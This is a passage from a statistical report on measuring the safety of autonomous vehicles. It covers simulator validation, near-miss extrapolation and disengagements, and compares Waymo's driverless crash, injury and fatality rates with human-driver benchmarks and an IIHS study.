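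Agreement on 99% of frames is also far too little to measure the rate of a rare event. If a planner makes five decisions a second, the remaining 1% amounts to 180 disagreements an hour, while a car with an M of 100,000 hours has one collision in 1.8 billion decisions. Most of the disagreements are presumably harmless, but the average doesn't show whether any are dangerous.

Simulating other road users realistically remains a weak point. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, the simulated road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event simulation because it commonly assumes simplified traffic models. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds biases in how simulated crashes happen and how often each kind occurs, and uses real crash records to correct these biases.

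### A simulator that is right for one car and wrong for another

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself. A simulator might predict one policy's accident probability almost perfectly, but that doesn't show it is accurate for a new policy. For example, the new policy might have a 10^-8 probability of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not include the drivers' reaction, because the old policy never provoked it.

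This objection is close to decisive for the strictest targets and much weaker for moderate ones. If the probability is per hour, the odd action alone would cause ten times the accidents allowed by a limit of 10^-9 per hour, but it would raise the collision rate of a vehicle with an M of 100,000 hours by only 0.1%. A simulator could also be wrong about something more frequent, but an error large enough to matter for an M of 100,000 hours would show up on the road much sooner than the odd action would.

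World models make the problem worse. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that these networks learn mostly from recordings of ordinary driving, so their predictions are least reliable for actions that the recorded drivers rarely took. Of the two driving world models tested in the paper, the one with more realistic images was worse at following the car's actions.

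They propose that a world model should pass five levels before anyone treats its results as evidence of safety. It has to produce coherent video, respond to the car's actions, and reject situations outside the limits its developers have checked. The developers must then be able to distinguish the model's failures from the car's, and show that simulated results predict real ones within those limits. This answers the objection by restricting what the simulator may be used to evaluate. A new policy that behaves very differently would fall outside the limits, and the developers would have to collect new road data for it.

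Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, offer a different reply, which doesn't require the simulator to be right. They measure something in n real scenes, simulate the same n scenes, and simulate k more. The estimate of the real average is

real average + β × (simulated average in the extra scenes − simulated average in the same scenes)

where β depends on how closely the simulated and real results agree. If the simulator has a constant error, the subtraction removes it. If the simulated results are unrelated to the real ones, β is close to zero and the estimate falls back on the real scenes. With the best β, the variance is multiplied by

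1 − ρ² × k ÷ (k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 real scenes and 781 extra simulated ones reduced the variance by 83%. The 138 scenes were then as informative as 807 real scenes without simulation. In a test with a four-legged robot, by contrast, the correlation was only 0.07 and the raw simulator results barely helped.

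The method works less well for collisions. If none of the real scenes contains a collision, the real results are all zero, so is the estimated β, and the simulator adds nothing to the estimate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and that rare extremes need separate work. Their driving data also all came from a single policy. A developer can repeat the comparison for each new policy, but for rare collisions that again means waiting for them to happen on the road.

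Developers also use world models to reproduce known failures, which requires less of the simulator. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes starting a simulation from a point shortly before a recorded failure to see whether the policy repeats it. The developer's road testers reported better driving after the policy was trained in the simulator, but the company published no measured results from the road.

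### From near misses to collisions

Near misses are surrogate events, meaning more frequent events that stand in for collisions. Engineers usually define them by time. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their speed and direction. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. Both measures are zero in a collision.

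Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record, can extrapolate from near misses to collisions. The engineer picks a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and records by how much the shortest time in each encounter falls below it. If the threshold is strict enough, these shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

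The scale σ describes the typical size of a shortfall. The shape ξ describes how quickly large shortfalls become rare, and when it is zero the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A collision is a shortfall of the full 1.5 seconds, so

1/M = near misses per hour × (1 + 1.5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The table applies this to a made-up vehicle that has one near miss every 50 hours, with a σ of 0.2 seconds.

| Shape ξ | Near misses per collision | M, hours |
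|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 million | 52 million |
| 0 | 1,800 | 90,000 |
| 0.1 | 270 | 13,500 |

A small change in the shape parameter ξ changes M by a factor of thousands. After 100 near misses, or 5,000 hours of driving, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data would be compatible with all three rows.

More driving narrows the range slowly. In the middle row, measuring M to within 20% at 95% confidence would take about 46,000 near misses, or 2.3 million hours, compared with 8.7 million hours if counting collisions. Using near misses reduces the driving by a factor of less than four, even if the distribution fits perfectly. If the engineer already knew that ξ was zero, the driving would fall by a factor of 32, but most of that reduction would come from the assumption about ξ.

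### Whether the ratio is stable

A simpler method estimates the mean time between collisions without the distribution, by dividing the mean time between near misses by the share of them that end in a collision. The developer has to take this share from earlier vehicles, because measuring it on the new one would mean waiting for collisions. A share based on 100 earlier collisions has a standard error of about 10% of its value, but the estimate applies to the new vehicle only if its share is the same.

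The argument for a stable ratio is that the same mistake can lead to either a near miss or a collision. A car that brakes half a second late may hit a cyclist or stop just short, depending on how much room there was. If most collisions happen this way, fewer near misses should mean fewer collisions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the relation between near misses and collisions holds in difficult, rare cases, and Liu and colleagues' simulations support that doubt. When pedestrians used a crosswalk, a car running Autoware hit none in 150 runs, and in 93% of the runs it waited several seconds after they had cleared its path. When pedestrians crossed elsewhere, it hit them in 79% of 99 runs. Someone who judged the car by its close calls at crosswalks would have thought it very cautious with pedestrians. Liu and colleagues chose these cases to cover different levels of risk, so the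 percentages are not rates in real traffic, but the ratio between near misses and collisions clearly differs between the two kinds of crossing.

Software updates can change the ratio too. Suppose 80% of a car's collisions are with objects it never detected, and so didn't try to avoid, and the other 20% come from braking too late. An update that prevents 90% of the late braking might remove almost 90% of the near misses but only 18% of the collisions. A developer who still used the old ratio would get a value of M about eight times too high.

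Separate ratios for each kind of encounter would reduce this error. Accelerated simulation can also help because it produces both near misses and crashes. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the weighted distributions of near misses matched those in natural simulated traffic. A developer could therefore compare the ratio across software versions in simulation and, if it changes, should not assume that it stays constant on the road.

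### Disengagements

Disengagements are an even less direct surrogate, because the human driver may take over to prevent a collision, out of caution, or because the car is blocking traffic. If a company's drivers wait longer before taking over, it reports fewer disengagements, but its testing may well be more dangerous.

Road conditions also affect the count. On the San Diego campus, the mean time between interventions was 106 seconds over the whole study, but it fell from 114 seconds in summer to 84 in autumn. The researchers attribute the drop to heavier traffic and many pedestrians at the start of term. Chance could also explain part of it, since the study recorded only about 240 interventions.

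Even a correct count of disengagements can't be compared directly with a count of human drivers' collisions. Feng and colleagues wrote that autonomous vehicles were still significantly less safe than human drivers, citing about 20 disengagements per million miles for the best vehicle in California's 2021 reports and 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers. But if fewer than about one in ten of those disengagements prevented a crash, the vehicle would have crashed less often than human drivers even without its safety driver.

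A developer can estimate this share by replaying each disengagement in a simulator without the human's intervention. If 5% of the replays end in a crash, 20 disengagements per million miles correspond to one crash per million miles, or an M of 40,000 hours at 25 mph. The estimate depends on how the simulator models other drivers' reactions in the last second or two, and real data for checking the model are scarcest for those moments. If the true share were 20%, M would be 10,000 hours.

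## What the records of driverless fleets show

Waymo is the only US company that publishes the mileage of a large driverless fleet in enough detail to calculate collision rates, so its record is the main direct evidence on mean time between collisions. By June 2026, its cars had driven far enough to show that they have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets, but not far enough to show the same for fatal crashes. Whether their mean time between collisions exceeds 100,000 hours depends on which collisions are counted.

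### Waymo's record through June 2026

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles under a rule called the Standing General Order. Waymo combines these reports with its own mileage on a public web page. Waymo counts 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. It also estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

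The counts in the table follow from the rates and percentages that Waymo gives for each city. Waymo reports miles, not hours, so the intervals are based on an assumed average speed of 20 mph, including stops. That speed is plausible for taxis in city traffic, but it was not measured.

| Crash counted | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's M, hours | 95% limits, hours | Human M, hours |
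|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 74,000 | 64,000 to 86,000 | 13,000 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 170,000 | 136,000 to 214,000 | 31,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 4.5 million | 1.5 to 22 million | 234,000 |

The fleet therefore meets a target of 100,000 hours for airbag crashes but not for injury crashes. A different average speed is unlikely to change either result. At 25 mph, every interval is a fifth shorter, and the lower limit for airbag crashes is still 109,000 hours. The interval between injury crashes would reach 100,000 hours only if the cars averaged less than 15 mph.

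Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on only three crashes, so from chance alone the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes.

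These figures pool every software version since 2020, but about four-fifths of the miles date from 2025 and 2026. The rates seem to have been fairly steady. Waymo's release for the 171 million miles through December 2025 implies about 119 injury crashes and 47 airbag crashes. There were roughly 64 and 33 more in the next 100 million miles. That is slightly fewer injury crashes and slightly more airbag crashes than expected at the earlier rates, and chance could easily explain both differences.

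The count of serious crashes was three in December and has not changed since. It may still rise, because Waymo includes a crash only once a police report confirms that someone was killed or seriously injured. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo counts only one serious crash in Phoenix, a fatal one in Tempe in 2025. The Scottsdale crash is missing either because the police classed the driver's injuries as less than serious or because Waymo did not yet have their report.

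Adding that crash would cut M for serious crashes from 4.5 million hours to 3.4 million, while the reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 95% to 93%. Waymo advises against stating intervals for a similar reason. In its example, one vehicle drives a million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. This is a good argument against subtracting one interval from another, but not against M itself, because dividing the intervals gives the right comparison.

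### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, has independently checked part of this record in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Automated vehicles' crash reports include many bumps that no human driver would report. To account for this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the written description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names" on the car.

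Three researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents once they accounted for duplicates and updates. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, while a human was driving, or without a real crash (a parking gate coming down on the car, for example), and two more that had no usable description. Of the remaining 736, they judged 80 to be police-reportable and 79 to be "maybe" police-reportable. At least two of the three had to agree on each case, and they discussed the cases where this didn't happen until they settled them. To be cautious, they counted the "maybe" cases as police-reportable.

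Waymo's cars had 64 of these 159 crashes while driving 50.0 million miles without a human at the wheel, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with 95% limits of 60% and 75%. At an average of 20 mph, the mean time between crashes is 39,000 hours for Waymo and 12,300 hours for human drivers.

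The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers chose to count. Of the 64 crashes, they were confident about only 25 and classed the other 39 as "maybe". Counting only those 25 makes Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate. Counting all 372 incidents from Waymo's driverless operation, including those the researchers thought nobody would report, gives a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. At that rate, M for any reported contact is about 6,700 hours.

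Teoh and colleagues checked their coding by looking for signs of police involvement in the federal records. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, an order that supports the coding. They also conclude that their method probably overstates how many crashes reach the police, but applying their percentages to all 736 incidents gives about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 in the study's count. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would still leave it 64% below the human rate. Police may also respond to a collision with a driverless taxi when they would ignore the same collision between two ordinary cars.

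A similar mismatch probably explains a much less favourable comparison. A press report in July 2026 gave self-driving vehicles 9.1 crashes per million miles and human drivers 4.1. The figures appear to come from a 2015 analysis by Schoettle and Sivak at the University of Michigan. According to Teoh and colleagues, that analysis added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. The adjustment makes the human figure more complete, but it assumes that the crashes people fail to report are like the minor contacts that developers must report. The comparison also covers test cars from a decade ago with safety drivers on board, so it has little bearing on today's driverless fleets.

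### Why the two sources agree

Waymo's data and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues show almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but the underlying rates are very different. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.77, while the IIHS study reports 0.28 against a benchmark of 1.49.

Both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times as high as the researchers', for different reasons. Waymo's rate for its fleet includes any crash in which someone alleged an injury, whereas the researchers left out cases such as one in which a person complained of pain and then walked away. They counted 14 injury crashes in 50 million miles, which gives an M of 178,000 hours at 20 mph instead of 74,000. Including seven crashes with injuries of unknown severity would lower it to 119,000. Whether the fleet meets a target of 100,000 hours between injury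 crashes therefore depends on what counts as an injury.

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo divides the number of police-reported injury crashes by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment. The table shows human injury crashes per million miles from both sources, and its middle column gives the IIHS rates after adjusting for the 32% that go unreported.

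| City | IIHS, reported to police | IIHS, with unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Unreported crashes explain nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high after the adjustment. Teoh and colleagues used the entire urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense city itself. A higher rate there is plausible, and Waymo's weighting method is reasonable in principle. But the San Francisco benchmark accounts for 553 of the 1,024 injury crashes Waymo would expect from human drivers, so the overall result depends on it more than on any other number.

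Replacing that one benchmark with 1.87 lowers the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 71%. A harsher test compares every injury alleged in a Waymo crash with only those human crashes that reached the police, averaged over whole urban areas. By that test, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes in the four cities that the IIHS study covers, and Waymo had 176, or 53% fewer. Because this comparison is unfair to Waymo on both counts, it is good evidence that the fleet has far fewer injury crashes than the average driver, even if the exact percentage is uncertain.

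The sources also disagree most about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's police-reportable crash rate only 35% lower there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. This may be partly because California's police data miss many crashes with only property damage, as Waymo (2025) points out in its release notes. In the IIHS figures, more than half of the human crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. If the police there seldom record minor crashes, the recorded human rate is too low and Waymo's advantage looks smaller than it is.

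Minor collisions have since become even harder to compare. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report every minor crash. A company must now report a crash without injuries if the damage exceeds $1,000, or if its vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. As a result, the data still include small bumps that the automated car causes but omit many that other drivers cause. No benchmark for human drivers is built that way, and Waymo has stopped publishing the comparison for property damage.

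### Roads, hours and drivers

Both sources leave freeways out of the human benchmark, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile and Waymo's cars hardly used them until late 2025. If Waymo's total of 271 million miles includes some freeway driving, which Waymo describes as limited, the number of crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance is slightly too high.

Neither source adjusts for the time of day, because human traffic counts are available only as annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the adjustment would matter if robotaxis drive more at night than other cars, which they may well do. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. More night driving could explain the difference, in which case the human benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The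 difference could also mean that Waymo's cars have more trouble in the dark. Mileage by hour of day, which Waymo must have for its own fleet, would settle the question.

Speed limits also differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24%). Weighting the benchmark by location accounts for some of this difference, but the IIHS study doesn't do that.

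Traffic counts don't separate careful drivers from drunk or distracted ones, so they can't be used to compare Waymo with careful drivers alone. Insurance data allow a partial substitute, a comparison with newer cars. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. The newer cars have more safety equipment, but this group still includes drunk and distracted drivers.

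Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury count. In 31 of the 64 police-reportable crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car, so fewer people could be hurt. Six of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car was occupied. If empty cars had the same proportion of injury crashes as occupied ones, the total would rise from 21 to about 29, and the reduction would shrink from 81% to about 74%. Counting airbag crashes avoids this problem, because a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in those crashes is 82%, about the same as for injury crashes.

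Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. A pedestrian or a city official cares about total injuries, and an empty car puts fewer people at risk. A passenger deciding whether to ride in a driverless car gains nothing from its empty trips. Empty trips also add traffic, which could cancel some of the benefit to the city.

### Fault and mileage

Waymo and the IIHS both compare all crashes, regardless of who caused them. This avoids arguments about blame, and it treats robotaxis and human drivers equally because both calculate the human crash rate per vehicle involved.

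Fault matters when a developer's target covers only the collisions its vehicle causes. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes, and possibly in 5 more. On that basis, the car caused one police-reportable crash per 250,000 to 500,000 hours of driving at 20 mph. These figures are rough because the researchers had to rely on short descriptions that the company had written and partly redacted.

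The same data suggest why the number of rear-end crashes has fallen so little. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead in only two of the 15 front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. In the other 13, someone ran into the Waymo car. That rate was 40% lower than for human drivers, but with so few crashes, the true rate could also be 3% higher. A computer can avoid following too closely, but it has less control over the driver behind. It may even make being hit from behind more likely if it brakes unexpectedly, and a count of all crashes would include those collisions.

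Neither comparison includes crashes that a Waymo car helped cause without being touched, such as a collision between two drivers swerving around it. Waymo leaves these out because police data on human drivers do not count untouched vehicles either. Excluding them from both sides is fair, but it misses a type of harm that could be more common with cars that sometimes stop in the road.

The mileage comes from Waymo alone. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not distance, and no outside body publishes an audit of the total. An error in the mileage would change M proportionally, but Waymo would have to be reporting 5.6 times its true mileage to account for the whole reduction in injury crashes, or about twice its true mileage under the harshest comparison with IIHS rates. Unreported crashes could also inflate M. Teoh and colleagues cite NHTSA's 2024 settlement with Cruise, which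 had failed to report fully how its car dragged a pedestrian. But NHTSA can investigate such failures, and airbag deployments and injuries on public streets are hard to hide in large numbers.

### Fatal crashes

At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in the period that its data cover. The website Humanoid Liability describes a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving an automated vehicle with nobody in it. (The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver.)

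The second death was in Tempe on 14 September 2025. According to Boing Boing (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo car, and less than a second later another vehicle struck him and drove off. The federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph. It was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian.

A third death occurred after the period the data cover, and outside the five cities. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man in August and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

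In the urban areas of the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate they would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had two, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time. The 95% limits for Waymo's rate run from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. At 20 mph, Waymo's interval between fatal crashes is 6.8 million hours, with limits of 1.9 million and 56 million. The EU's indicative criterion of 10 million hours between deaths lies within that range, so the record doesn't establish whether Waymo meets it.

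The benchmark is uncertain too. It covers whole urban areas, including roads faster than those where Waymo mostly drives, and crashes at higher speeds are more likely to be fatal. If the right figure for Waymo's streets were four fatal crashes instead of six, a fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer 24% of the time.

With two fatal crashes, the fleet would need a total of about 285 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human rate. It would reach that total in a few more weeks of driving. With three, it would need about 350 million. Recalculating after every death would raise the chance of passing by luck, as extending a failed test does. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and instead counts them together with serious injuries.

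The few cases available give no evidence that deaths have fallen by 95%, as serious crashes have. Under Waymo's definitions, both fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones. For human drivers, about one serious crash in ten would be fatal at the rates used here. If the same proportion held for Waymo's cars, there would be only about a 3% chance of two or more of the three being fatal. However, three crashes are too few to establish that the proportion is different, and the two benchmarks cover different areas.

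Nothing in the reports suggests that the Waymo car caused the deaths in Tempe or Dallas. The figure for human drivers also includes vehicles that other people ran into, so these crashes belong in a comparison of how often vehicles are involved in fatal crashes, but they matter less for judging Waymo's driving.

Waymo has indirect evidence about deaths from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes it plausible that widespread use would prevent many deaths, since speeding and drink-driving cause so many of them. The simulations cannot measure how often the software would cause fatal crashes that a human would have avoided, because they include only crashes that humans had.

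### What small fleets can establish

Even in Waymo's data, a record of no serious crashes establishes little in the cities with less driving. Its page lists 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because the cars had none there. The last column gives the highest serious-crash rate, relative to human drivers, that is compatible with zero such crashes at 95% confidence.

| City | Miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Highest compatible rate |
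|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 70% below human |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 16% below human |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 58% above human |

The Atlanta result is thus compatible with a fleet considerably more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo (2026) highlighted it three months earlier, when the cars had driven 5.4 million miles there and human drivers would have averaged 1.2 serious crashes over the same distance. Drivers of average safety would have had none about 30% of the time. The reduction in injury crashes there is better evidence, because human drivers would have had dozens of those.

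Too little driving can also make a fleet look more dangerous than it is, as happened in Austin. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate there was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The confidence limits ran from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. By June 2026 the cars had driven 38 times as far in the city and, by Waymo's count, had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

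A new robotaxi service needs to drive about 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash to show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate of 4.06 per million miles. A fleet as good as Waymo's would have a 39% chance of driving that far without one. A service with a few dozen cars may therefore drive for a year or more before anyone can say whether it is safer than human drivers, even for fairly minor crashes. Showing the same for serious injuries, at Waymo's benchmark rate, would take 14 million miles without one.

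Other companies' crashes are public, but their mileage mostly isn't. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars before the company stopped operating them in October 2023. Their crash rate would have matched the human average if they had driven 10 million miles, but would have been twice as high if they had driven 5 million. Without mileage figures, no one can calculate M for Zoox or Tesla's robotaxis from the federal crash reports alone, either.

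IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately, and one complete record per crash, graded on the injury scale that police use. Reading hundreds of crash descriptions by hand took so long that their results, published in July 2026, stop at the end of 2024. More than four-fifths of the miles in Waymo's current total were driven after that.
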